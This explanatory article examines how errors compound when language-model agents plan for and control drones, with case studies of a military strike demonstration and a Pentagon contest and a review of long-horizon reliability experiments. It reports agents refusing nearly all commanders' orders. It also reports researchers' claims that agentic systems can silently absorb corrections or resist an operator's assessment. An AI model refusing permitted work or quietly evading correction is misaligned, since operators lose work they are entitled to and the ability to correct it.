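# Error compounding in language-model agents that plan for and control uncrewed vehicles

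## How a language model directs a vehicle through a loop of tool calls

An uncrewed system is a drone, ground vehicle or boat with no person aboard. Operators have long steered such vehicles by remote control or loaded them with a list of coordinates to visit. Since about 2023, engineers have also connected them to language models, programs that take in and produce text, so that operators can give orders in ordinary words. The model may write a plan for the vehicle, or it may send the commands itself and change the plan as events unfold. Armed forces are now testing prototypes.

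Any of those decisions can be wrong, and later decisions build on earlier ones. Error compounding is the fall in mission success, or the growth in deviation from the intended course, as errors add up or cause further errors over many steps. Its severity depends heavily on who or what acts between one decision and the next.

A language model produces only text, so it needs a harness to control a vehicle. The harness is software that builds the model's input, carries out its requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that specifies an action, such as flying to a coordinate. A language-model agent is a model that runs in this loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Each pass of the loop is a step, and the number of dependent steps a mission needs is its horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547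 papers on long tasks, treats the horizon as a property of the task, not the model. It also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so most published results about "a model" are about a model and a harness together.

### A square survey, step by step

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a command server that connects language models to drones running ArduPilot or PX4, the two main open-source autopilots. An autopilot is the conventional onboard software that keeps a vehicle stable and carries out movement commands. One test order was to fly a square with 60-metre sides at a height of 20 metres, going north, east, south, then west back to the start, with a check at each corner and a landing at the end. The tests supplied the order as text. If an operator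 spoke it instead, transcription software would first have to convert it to text, which could also introduce errors.

Before the model makes any decision, the harness retrieves descriptions of the 98 tools that DroneServer offers. These total about 22,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. The harness sends the descriptions with every request to the model, along with the operator's order and a short standing instruction. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

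The model's first reply might contain a one-sentence plan (take off, fly four legs, land) and a tool call to arm the motors. The harness passes the call to DroneServer, which runs it through a fixed series of checks. These test whether the client has permission, the vehicle is in a fit state, the height and speed are within bounds, and the target lies inside the geofence, the boundary that software stops the vehicle from crossing. If a check fails, the server returns a text refusal that gives the reason and a remedy, and the drone stays where it is. If the call passes, the server translates it into MAVLink, the standard message format for drones, and the autopilot acknowledges it. The takeoff command goes through the same steps.

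The model has no process running while the drone climbs, and no clock, so it can get the drone's altitude only by making another tool call. The aircraft streams telemetry (position, speed, battery and status data) to the server, which keeps the latest values, and the harness adds them as text to the end of the model's input. Once the input shows that the drone is at 20 metres, the model requests a flight to a point 60 metres north. The reply "success" means only that the autopilot accepted the command, so the model has to request the position again, perhaps several times, before it turns the drone east. One of the monitoring tools counts a drone as having arrived when it is within 20 metres of the target, which is a third of the length of this square's side.

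The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, sending only a message such as a report that the square is complete. The harness then stops, whether or not the drone has flown the square.

This mission takes about twelve dependent steps if every step is done correctly and no position check is repeated: arm, take off, four moves, four arrival checks, land, confirm. Real flights use more than the minimum. On 14 August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made ten tool calls over 26 seconds just to make a real quadcopter take off, hover and land. Step accuracy is the probability that a single step is correct. Unless it is perfect, the chance of getting every step right shrinks with each added step.

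### Who does what, and how fast

The layers run at very different speeds. The model timings below are medians from Ramos Silva and Burke's 2026 simulator tests of eleven model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview and Grok 4.5.

| Layer | What it does | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Gives the order and reads the final message; on real flights a safety pilot also holds a radio override | No fixed pace |
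| Language model | Chooses the next tool call from the text in its context window | 0.65 to 3.05 seconds per decision |
| Harness | Builds the input, forwards tool calls, adds results | Mostly waits for the model |
| Command server | Checks and translates commands, stores telemetry | 0.17 to 0.50 seconds for a command and its reply |
| Autopilot | Stabilises the vehicle and flies it to the target | Hundreds of corrections a second |

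The model figures apply to large models running in a provider's data centre. Small models on a consumer laptop took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds per decision.

PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the autopilot's controllers nested in a cascade. An outer controller handles position, an inner one handles how fast the aircraft rotates, and both rely on a filter's running estimate of the aircraft's position and motion. These controllers keep running without new input from the language model. If the network drops or the model takes half a minute to answer, the drone stays level and the autopilot's own rules make it circle, hover or return home. Because the autopilot follows a wrong command as steadily as a correct one, the model's mistakes usually send the drone smoothly to the wrong place or altitude and rarely look like bad flying.

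DroneServer's checks run before the model's choice reaches the aircraft, so a wrong one can still be stopped. They take a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call. Runtime assurance is a related but stricter approach, in which a simple verified component monitors an unverified one and overrides it when a safety limit is near. Both approaches protect only against errors that someone could write a rule for. A geofence, for example, can keep a drone inside the survey area but can't ensure that it surveys the right field there.

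### Three ways to use the same model

The square survey uses a model in the most demanding way, which is not the most common. In the simplest use, the model gives one output and a person reviews it. For example, an operator asks for a suitable route, then corrects or discards the answer. A wrong answer cannot affect the vehicle until the operator acts on it.

In another use, a person approves a plan once and conventional software executes it. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, built a system that begins as the simplest use and ends as this one. The pilot describes a mission in a chat, and the model extracts the kinds of places to visit and the limits to respect. Conventional algorithms plan the route and the detailed path, the pilot can drag waypoints on a map, and a safety pilot monitors the flight. The system handled missions ranging from a five-drone forest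 patrol to a relocation from New York to Los Angeles with refuelling stops. The language model only interpreted instructions, because Yuan and colleagues judged current models too limited for safety-critical flight decisions.

DroneServer can also work this way. It checks a complete list of waypoints against the geofence and uploads the list to the autopilot, after which the model only monitors the flight. Fixed rules send the drone home at 25% battery and land it at 10%.

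The remaining use is the loop of the square survey, in which the model keeps acting and can retask the vehicle in flight. On the five-level scale that Yuan and colleagues propose, from a model that parses instructions to a model that serves as autopilot, they put their own system at Level 1, and Ramos Silva and Burke put theirs at Level 4. Loops were still the minority in the earlier research. Of 22 previous systems that Ramos Silva and Burke examined, twelve had the model produce a program, a mission file or a parsed instruction once and then drop out of control. (That does not mean a person read the output before the drone flew it. A single output and human approval are separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other.)

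Before takeoff, a person can read every waypoint in an approved plan, and software can test every waypoint against a map, but the world may change after the approval. When a model keeps choosing actions during the flight, there is no complete plan to check beforehand. Its opening plan is a statement of intent, and the actual sequence of actions exists only once the vehicle has carried it out.

### Why a mistake changes what the model sees next

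A model that acts in a loop writes part of its own future input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and the drone harness runs the same kind of loop. After each step, Codex appends the model's latest reasoning, its tool call and the result to the existing input, then sends the whole text back to the model for the next decision. The model keeps no memory between requests, so it has no separate record of the mission with which to correct errors or omissions in the text. When the text grows past a threshold, Codex makes room by replacing the history with a shorter representation of it, a step called context compaction. In the drone tests, the mission's starting point, its legs and the condition for finishing existed only in the context window.

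So a mistake in the record can affect later decisions. If the model writes "corner one reached" when the drone is 15 metres short, it bases its next decision partly on that false statement.

The error can also carry forward through the drone's physical position, which is the more serious route for a vehicle. Suppose the drone stops those 15 metres short and the model then orders it to fly 60 metres east from its current position. Every remaining corner shifts 15 metres south, and the drone finishes 15 metres south of its launch point even if it flies each later leg perfectly. If the model had instead calculated all four corners from the launch point at the start, the second command would bring the drone to the correct corner and the error would disappear after one leg. Whether the error persists therefore depends on whether later commands are measured from the drone's actual position or from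 the original reference point.

The example also shows an advantage of a loop over a fixed plan, which is that fresh telemetry gives the model chances to notice and fix problems. On one of the August 2026 flights, Claude Haiku 4.5 took over a real drone that was already armed and hovering low, and DroneServer rejected the model's takeoff command. The model read the flight mode, replaced the takeoff with a relative climb and completed the mission. A fixed script would probably have stopped at the rejection.

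An agent's behavior over a loop is harder to predict than a single output. A tester can check a single output by giving the model the same order a hundred times and reading the answers. With an agent, the tester controls only the first input, and each later input depends on earlier actions. Models also pick their words with some randomness, so the same model, order and starting conditions can produce different action sequences, which is called run-to-run divergence. By the tenth step, two runs may have little in common. High step accuracy measured on correct histories is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on steps that follow a mistake.

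### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use separate terms for the cause of a problem, the problem itself and its consequences, all of which can be called "error" in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For a vehicle, the failure is a mission not carried out as specified.

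Ramos Silva and Burke's battery rule illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. The programming library beneath DroneServer documents remaining charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one version of ArduPilot it returned a percentage, 77.0 for a battery at 77%. The mismatch of units is the fault, and the resulting error is a stored charge a hundred times too high. If the drone lands with half its battery left, the error does no harm and nobody notices it. If the flight runs long, the charge never appears to drop below 0.25, so the drone is never ordered to return home, and the result may be a failure. Ramos Silva and Burke caught the mismatch and corrected for it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, which is why counting failed missions understates how often a system was in a wrong state.

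One component's failure can be the next component's fault. If a server reports that a drone completed a mission it never flew, the server has failed, and the model has received a false input that it may repeat to the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute a large share of their failed missions to defects of this kind in their own software. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" also matter here because investigators may not be able to determine whether a wrong coordinate came from an ambiguous order, a misleading tool description or the model itself.

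An operator can often correct an error before it becomes a failure. This is no longer possible once the vehicle takes an irreversible action, such as releasing a weapon.

### What "predictable" means to an operator

*Mystery Machines* (2020), a notice from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research about its study of military AI, describes "significant ambiguity" over what makes an intelligent system predictable. For an operator's purposes, a system could be called predictable if the operator knows what it will do, within what limits, and how often it will do something else.

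An agent can complete the same mission in different ways, so knowing that it will succeed is not enough to predict what it will do. A drone might survey a square clockwise one day and anticlockwise the next, succeeding both times, but the pilot of a nearby aircraft needs to know which direction it will fly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring an agent's whole trajectory as well as its final result.

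Engineers can enforce limits on a vehicle without understanding the model that directs it. For the real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke set a 3-metre ceiling, a top speed of 2 metres a second and a geofence just inside the net of the flight cage, so they knew roughly where the drone could go without having to predict the model's choices.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on foreseeable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If a drone completes 90 surveys in 100 and fails only in strong wind, its operator can avoid the failures by keeping it on the ground on windy days. The operator has no such option if a drone with the same success rate fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches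 its results, so that tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. That would help an operator decide when to step in, but it is only part of what the operator needs.

Any measured frequency also depends on the test conditions. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that autonomous systems may perform differently in the field and will have failures that are inevitable yet impossible to anticipate. Samples are often small, too. Ramos Silva and Burke ran most missions five times per model on each autopilot, and by the statistical interval they use, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. They did not calculate any rate from their 27 scored flights on real aircraft, which all took place inside a cage.

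## The Fury strike demonstration and the Pentagon's orchestrator contest

In February 2026 Scout AI, a defence start-up in Sunnyvale, California, showed language-model agents carrying out an outdoor strike with live explosives. A ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. The demonstration used the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. An orchestrator takes a single order, divides it among several vehicles and coordinates them.

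A commander entered a short order, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission, according to TechSpot's summary of a WIRED report. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size.) The large model delegated the work to models of around 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each of these also acted as an agent, sending sub-commands to the driving or flight software beneath it.

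The design resembles DroneServer's in one respect. Scout AI (2026) says in its own release that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and tool definitions, writes commands in the format that the vehicle's software accepts, and leaves the flight controllers unchanged. One system can therefore run vehicles from different makers, but the documentation becomes a possible source of faults, like the mismatched battery units in DroneServer's library.

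Fury uses vision-language-action models, which take in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, then produce instructions for the robot to carry out, according to Flaherty in *Swarm control*. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told WIRED that the company starts with the kind of general model that large technology firms build and retrains it for mission planning and perception. Retraining has a practical purpose, since agents derived from the best-known language models rejected military commanders' orders about 98% of the time in a paper cited by Defense One (2026). A model that refuses nearly every order is useless to a commander, though one that never refuses will not decline a bad order.

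### What the commander approved

The public accounts are too coarse to list individual tool calls, but they do allow a list of the main decisions.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Reported human part |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Commander | Made the decision |
| Write the mission plan | Planning model | Commander approves it before execution, according to Scout AI |
| Give each vehicle its task | Planning model | Supervision |
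| Choose driving and flight commands | Models on the vehicles | Supervision |
| Release the drones and send them to the target | Ground vehicle | Supervision |
| Identify the target vehicle | One of the drones | Supervision |
| Redirect the other vehicles and order the next actions | Planning model | Supervision |
| Clear a drone to detonate | Software | None in real time, according to TechSpot |
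| Assess the damage | Fury | Supervision |

Scout AI and the press emphasized different aspects of the demonstration. In its February release, the company stressed that Fury submits its plan to the commander and keeps a person "in the loop for supervision". WIRED reported that the AI decided for itself how to proceed during parts of the mission, and TechSpot reported that the strike sequence ran without real-time human intervention. By April, Scout AI was also emphasizing autonomy. Its announcement of a $100 million funding round, carried by Intelligence Community News, described the demonstration as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission".

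These descriptions can all be true if a person approved the plan and nobody had to approve anything afterwards. But Fury changes the plan after it is approved. When one drone identified the target vehicle, the orchestrator redirected the others, adjusted their tasks and put the next actions in order. The vehicles therefore carried out a later version of the plan than the one the commander approved. Neither Scout AI nor TechSpot mentions a second approval.

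A commander who reads a plan can check that it names the right area, the right kind of vehicle and a sensible order of events, but not whether a drone will later identify the right truck. That identification matters more than anything else in the table because releasing a weapon is irreversible. A supervisor could in principle catch a misidentification, but would have to notice it in time to act. According to TechSpot, the vehicle took minutes to reach its waypoint and send out its drones, and the clearance to detonate came seconds later.

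MIT Lincoln Laboratory's agentic flight planner contrasts with Fury because its output is a plan. A planner can also run in a loop and build one mistaken assumption on another, but its errors stay in the draft until someone acts on it. After approval, Fury's errors directly affect how vehicles move.

### One success and the failure rate

The demonstration shows that the chain can work from order to explosion on real hardware, but it provides very little evidence about how often the chain fails. By the statistical interval that Ramos Silva and Burke use, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%. Scout AI would need about 73 successes in a row to raise that lower limit to 95%.

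Even 21% is generous, because it assumes that nobody picked the attempt for its result, and a company naturally publishes the run that worked. A system that succeeds 30% of the time would have about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and film of that success would look the same as film of a system that never fails. Neither Scout AI's release nor TechSpot gives the number of attempts.

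The conditions also matter, because the truck was unarmed and could not fire back, and presumably nobody was jamming the drones' radio links or parking similar trucks nearby to confuse them.

A destroyed truck is also weak evidence of how well the steps leading to it went. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, one of Fury's selling points is that it can correct itself and work around obstacles that nobody wrote code for. A successful mission might therefore contain no errors, or five errors that Fury recovered from, and the second kind would give much more reason to worry about the next mission. Scout AI probably has the data to tell them apart. Flaherty reports that its engineers use a tool from the company Nominal to store spoken notes from field tests, synchronised with video and telemetry, so they can review what happened. With those records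 for every run, failures included, an outsider could begin to estimate how often Fury goes wrong and how often it recovers.

Scout AI estimated in February that Fury needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

### What the Pentagon asked for

Fury shares part of its name with the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a Pentagon contest that began a month earlier. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched the contest with the Navy on 13 January 2026. It offers up to $100 million in awards, and companies had until 25 January to apply.

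In its launch notice, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit asks for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a whole fleet, whatever the make of the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. He also said that the human, as the ethical decision maker, must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he looked forward to striking at increased speed and tempo.

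Those two goals conflict. The software is meant to let one person direct many vehicles, but a person who can follow one vehicle that pauses for approval at each stage will find it much harder to follow a dozen that replan every few seconds.

The contest runs in sprints of rising difficulty, and a company that fails to complete one is eliminated. According to DroneDJ (2026), it has five phases, which start with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases add "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last covers a mission from "launch to termination". Elimination quickly shows which systems can do a task at all, but it measures reliability only if each system repeats the task many times, in varied conditions, with the failures counted.

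The companies involved differ in how much they want their models to do. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with the matter describe a narrow role for OpenAI, which had partnered with two of the selected defence companies. Its technology would translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered as competitors, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

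When the Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the program had advanced, it had not published any results. It promised to do so when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there is no public figure yet for how often any of the competing orchestrators misinterpreted an order, lost a vehicle or failed a mission.

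### How much a translator decides

OpenAI's limit is close to what some defence officials want for the whole field. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that several of them had concerns about building generative AI into weapons platforms and stressed that it should translate commands and not control what drones do. (The Pentagon's own AI strategy, published that January, aims to spread AI agents widely across the battlefield.)

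The limit would remove much of the compounding, because a model that translates an order only once cannot build a second mistake on its first. A mistranslation would still reach the drones if nobody read it beforehand.

The kind of order the model translates also matters. New Atlas contrasts "move forward 10 meters" with "find the red vehicle". The first has essentially one correct translation. The second leaves open where to look, in what pattern, how many drones to send, and what to do about two red vehicles. If conventional search software makes those decisions, the language model is only a translator, but if the model makes them itself, it has become a planner. Donovan's "desired effects" are orders of the second kind. A promise that a model will only translate therefore means little unless one knows what software receives its output.

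Older systems do not have this problem in the same form. Researchers quoted by Defense One say that a drone following waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", and that a pre-programmed targeting system cannot absorb a correction. Agentic systems can do both, and can also resist an operator's assessment, in ways that planners and monitors may not see. The researchers argue that current rules provide no way to detect, measure or respond to these failures. The absorbed correction is probably the worst of the three for a supervisor, who believes that the system has accepted the correction and stops watching for the mistake.

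A waypoint drone can still fly to the wrong place if a person types the wrong coordinate, and it will not detect that the target has left. The older system's mistakes are easier to trace and predict, but its operator gives up the ability to adapt.

### The dispute over reliability

While Anthropic was competing in the contest, it was also arguing with the Pentagon over whether models should control weapons. In February 2026 it stated that the most capable AI models of the day were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it needed to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from doing business with Anthropic.

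The reply was mostly about whether the supplier or the government sets the limits, and it did little to address the claim about reliability. Anthropic's objection was also narrower than it may sound. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company had submitted a proposal for the orchestrator challenge during the negotiations. One can believe that a model is good enough to help a commander direct drones but not good enough to choose and attack targets alone. How much those two uses differ depends on what the human does, and in Fury's case a human gave approval at the start and supervised afterwards.

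Officials base their case for the orchestrator on how it helps the operator. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's drone effort, says that it puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". He says the software cuts the operator's workload, speeds up the response and gives commanders more options. The argument has some merit, because an operator who no longer has to steer five vehicles through five different control panels has more attention left to check whether the vehicles are doing the right thing. It would be stronger with evidence that operators use their spare attention this way and catch errors in time. They could instead be given more vehicles, and the department's plans point in that direction, since it wants the program to help it use low-cost, consumable drones in mass.

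The Pentagon is already setting up an organisation to run them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Project Agincourt's leaders have set near-term deadlines for the new command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, accepts part of each side's case. According to TechSpot's summary, he thinks the United States has to bring AI into its defence applications to remain competitive. He also thinks it is hard to verify that models of this kind behave reliably and securely, particularly when related civilian models sometimes fail at much simpler tasks such as online shopping. Anthropic and the Pentagon could both accept these points, but they would still disagree about whether to field the systems before they can be verified, and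 a film of one destroyed truck can't resolve that disagreement.

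## Do small errors multiply? Experiments on long chains of steps

Even without published failure rates for Fury or its competitors, an outsider can calculate how much a mission depends on the accuracy of each step. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the mission. All $n$ steps then succeed with probability $p^n$. An agent with 99% step accuracy would complete the twelve-step square survey 89% of the time, but a 100-step mission only 37% of the time. With 99.9% step accuracy, it would complete the 100-step mission 90% of the time.

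To find the longest mission that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$, set $p^n = s$ and solve for $n$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a step accuracy of 99%, the success rate drops to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and emphasize that small gains in step accuracy make much longer missions possible. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though a short test would hardly detect the difference. The formula also explains why even a good agent fails on long missions, since it makes occasional errors and a long mission gives it many chances to make one. An operator who needs 99% of missions to succeed has more reason for pessimism, because the horizon at that standard is one step for an agent with 99% step accuracy and ten steps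 for one with 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, steps are independent and errors are never corrected. Experiments since 2025 give reasons to doubt all three assumptions, though missions don't always fail more often when the assumptions are wrong.

### Keeping a running total

In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues published a test that ruled out planning as a source of error. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between -99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and required them to answer without reasoning first.

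All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, which is well below the near-perfect first turn. The accuracy of individual turns did in fact fall as the runs went on. (Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.)

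To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This drop largely disappeared in the largest models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after 100 error-free turns. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that a model learns in training to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

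Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why a run first goes wrong. By the strict standard behind $p^n$, the run has already failed by then. Self-conditioning matters more on real missions, where one mistake is often survivable. A drone that overshoots a corner can fly back, but it is less likely to recover if the overshoot makes its next decision less accurate. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed labelled failures from more realistic agent tests and judged that an effect similar to self-conditioning had occurred in roughly 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. They concede that such judgements are subjective.

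Reasoning before answering greatly changed the results. With it, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words when answering directly. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%.

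That result strongly supports the hopeful reading, and these models are now more than a year old. But the test conditions favour the model, because the list stays the same while it works, no tool returns a misleading "success", and there is no time limit, as there often is for a drone in flight.

### Several error rates in one run

A model's accuracy can differ greatly between tasks within the same step, which a single figure for step accuracy doesn't show. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, and its errors in addition and copying stayed roughly level. But the rate at which runs made their first error in spotting repeats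 rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, partly because later steps required remembering codes from much further back.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count, which had been perfect, was wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were hardly affected. So a component that looks reliable in a clean test may fail when irrelevant text is added.

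In a follow-up, Serval altered one of the model's own replies so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number. When each later message opened with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. An uncrewed system gets such reminders for only some facts. Telemetry keeps supplying the drone's position, but if the model miscounts the buildings it has searched, no sensor will correct the number.

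Stronger models' success rates also deviate from $p^n$. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on repetitive tasks such as shifting every letter in a string by one place or adding long numbers. In all 19 combinations of model and task that they analysed, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length, between 7 and 344 items, and then collapsed more abruptly than a constant error rate would predict. They infer that errors at different positions influence each other, but an error rate that rises with length would produce the same curve, and they leave the mechanism open. The models also gave each answer in a single long reply, without receiving new results between steps as an agent does.

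### Longer tasks and sudden drops

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how the success of agents with tools varies with task length. They ran ten models with downloadable weights on 396 programming, web research and document tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 episodes. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In the simpler harness, mean success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and was 52.1% on longer tasks.

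Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than $p^n$. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as about four short ones and raise the model's short-task success rate to the fourth power. This gives 33%, but the actual success rate was 22.2%. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other models.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes, predicted | 30 to 120 minutes, actual | Over 120 minutes, actual |
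|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on these tasks. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which Khanal and colleagues count as two short ones, about half did worse than predicted. The number of short tasks that a longer task counts as is also a guess. If each of the longer tasks counts as six short ones, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, slightly below its actual result of 22%.

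Human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The study is therefore good evidence that most agents do worse on longer tasks and that some lose far less than others, but much weaker evidence about whether their errors are independent.

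One of its findings suggests that some attempts fail before errors can accumulate. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts at short tasks without completing the first subtask, compared with 25% of its attempts at the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. A simpler explanation is that the long tasks are harder from the start.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) controlled task length more directly in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their test suite, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting or chaining subtasks that even a perfect agent could not skip. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, success rates held steady or declined gently as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply. In contrast, $p^n$ falls fastest at the start.

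The task length at which performance dropped depended on the kind of work. Agents handling databases and operating systems maintained moderate success longest, web agents collapsed early, and agents directing simulated robots got much worse after even a small extension. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when the task requires three steps in sequence. Of the four kinds of work, directing robots is the closest to flying a drone, so a horizon measured on office software may be far too optimistic for a vehicle.

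A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven types, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on 40 of them. The types include misreading the environment, forgetting an instruction that is still in the context window, and building on an earlier error. Faulty sub-plans were among the most common causes of failure. Each added subtask makes the plan harder as well as the run longer, so some of the sharp drop in success may come from harder decisions rather than accumulated errors.

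Average success rates can also hide a split between runs that go fine and runs that derail catastrophically. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues argue that outcomes tend to be one or the other, and they call independent compounding a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to test against. Their clearest example is Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These derailments were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

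For a vehicle, this would make the average deviation misleading. If a drone usually stays within two metres of its track but occasionally leaves the area altogether, an average of 20 metres overstates the error on most flights and understates it on the rest.

### Does the risk change during a run?

The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50% horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant risk, the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. *Measuring AI Ability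 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones, somewhat shorter than they would be under a constant risk.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. This implies that agents succeed less often on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon than the half-life model predicts, so the 99% horizon is probably even shorter than predicted. How much shorter is unclear, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

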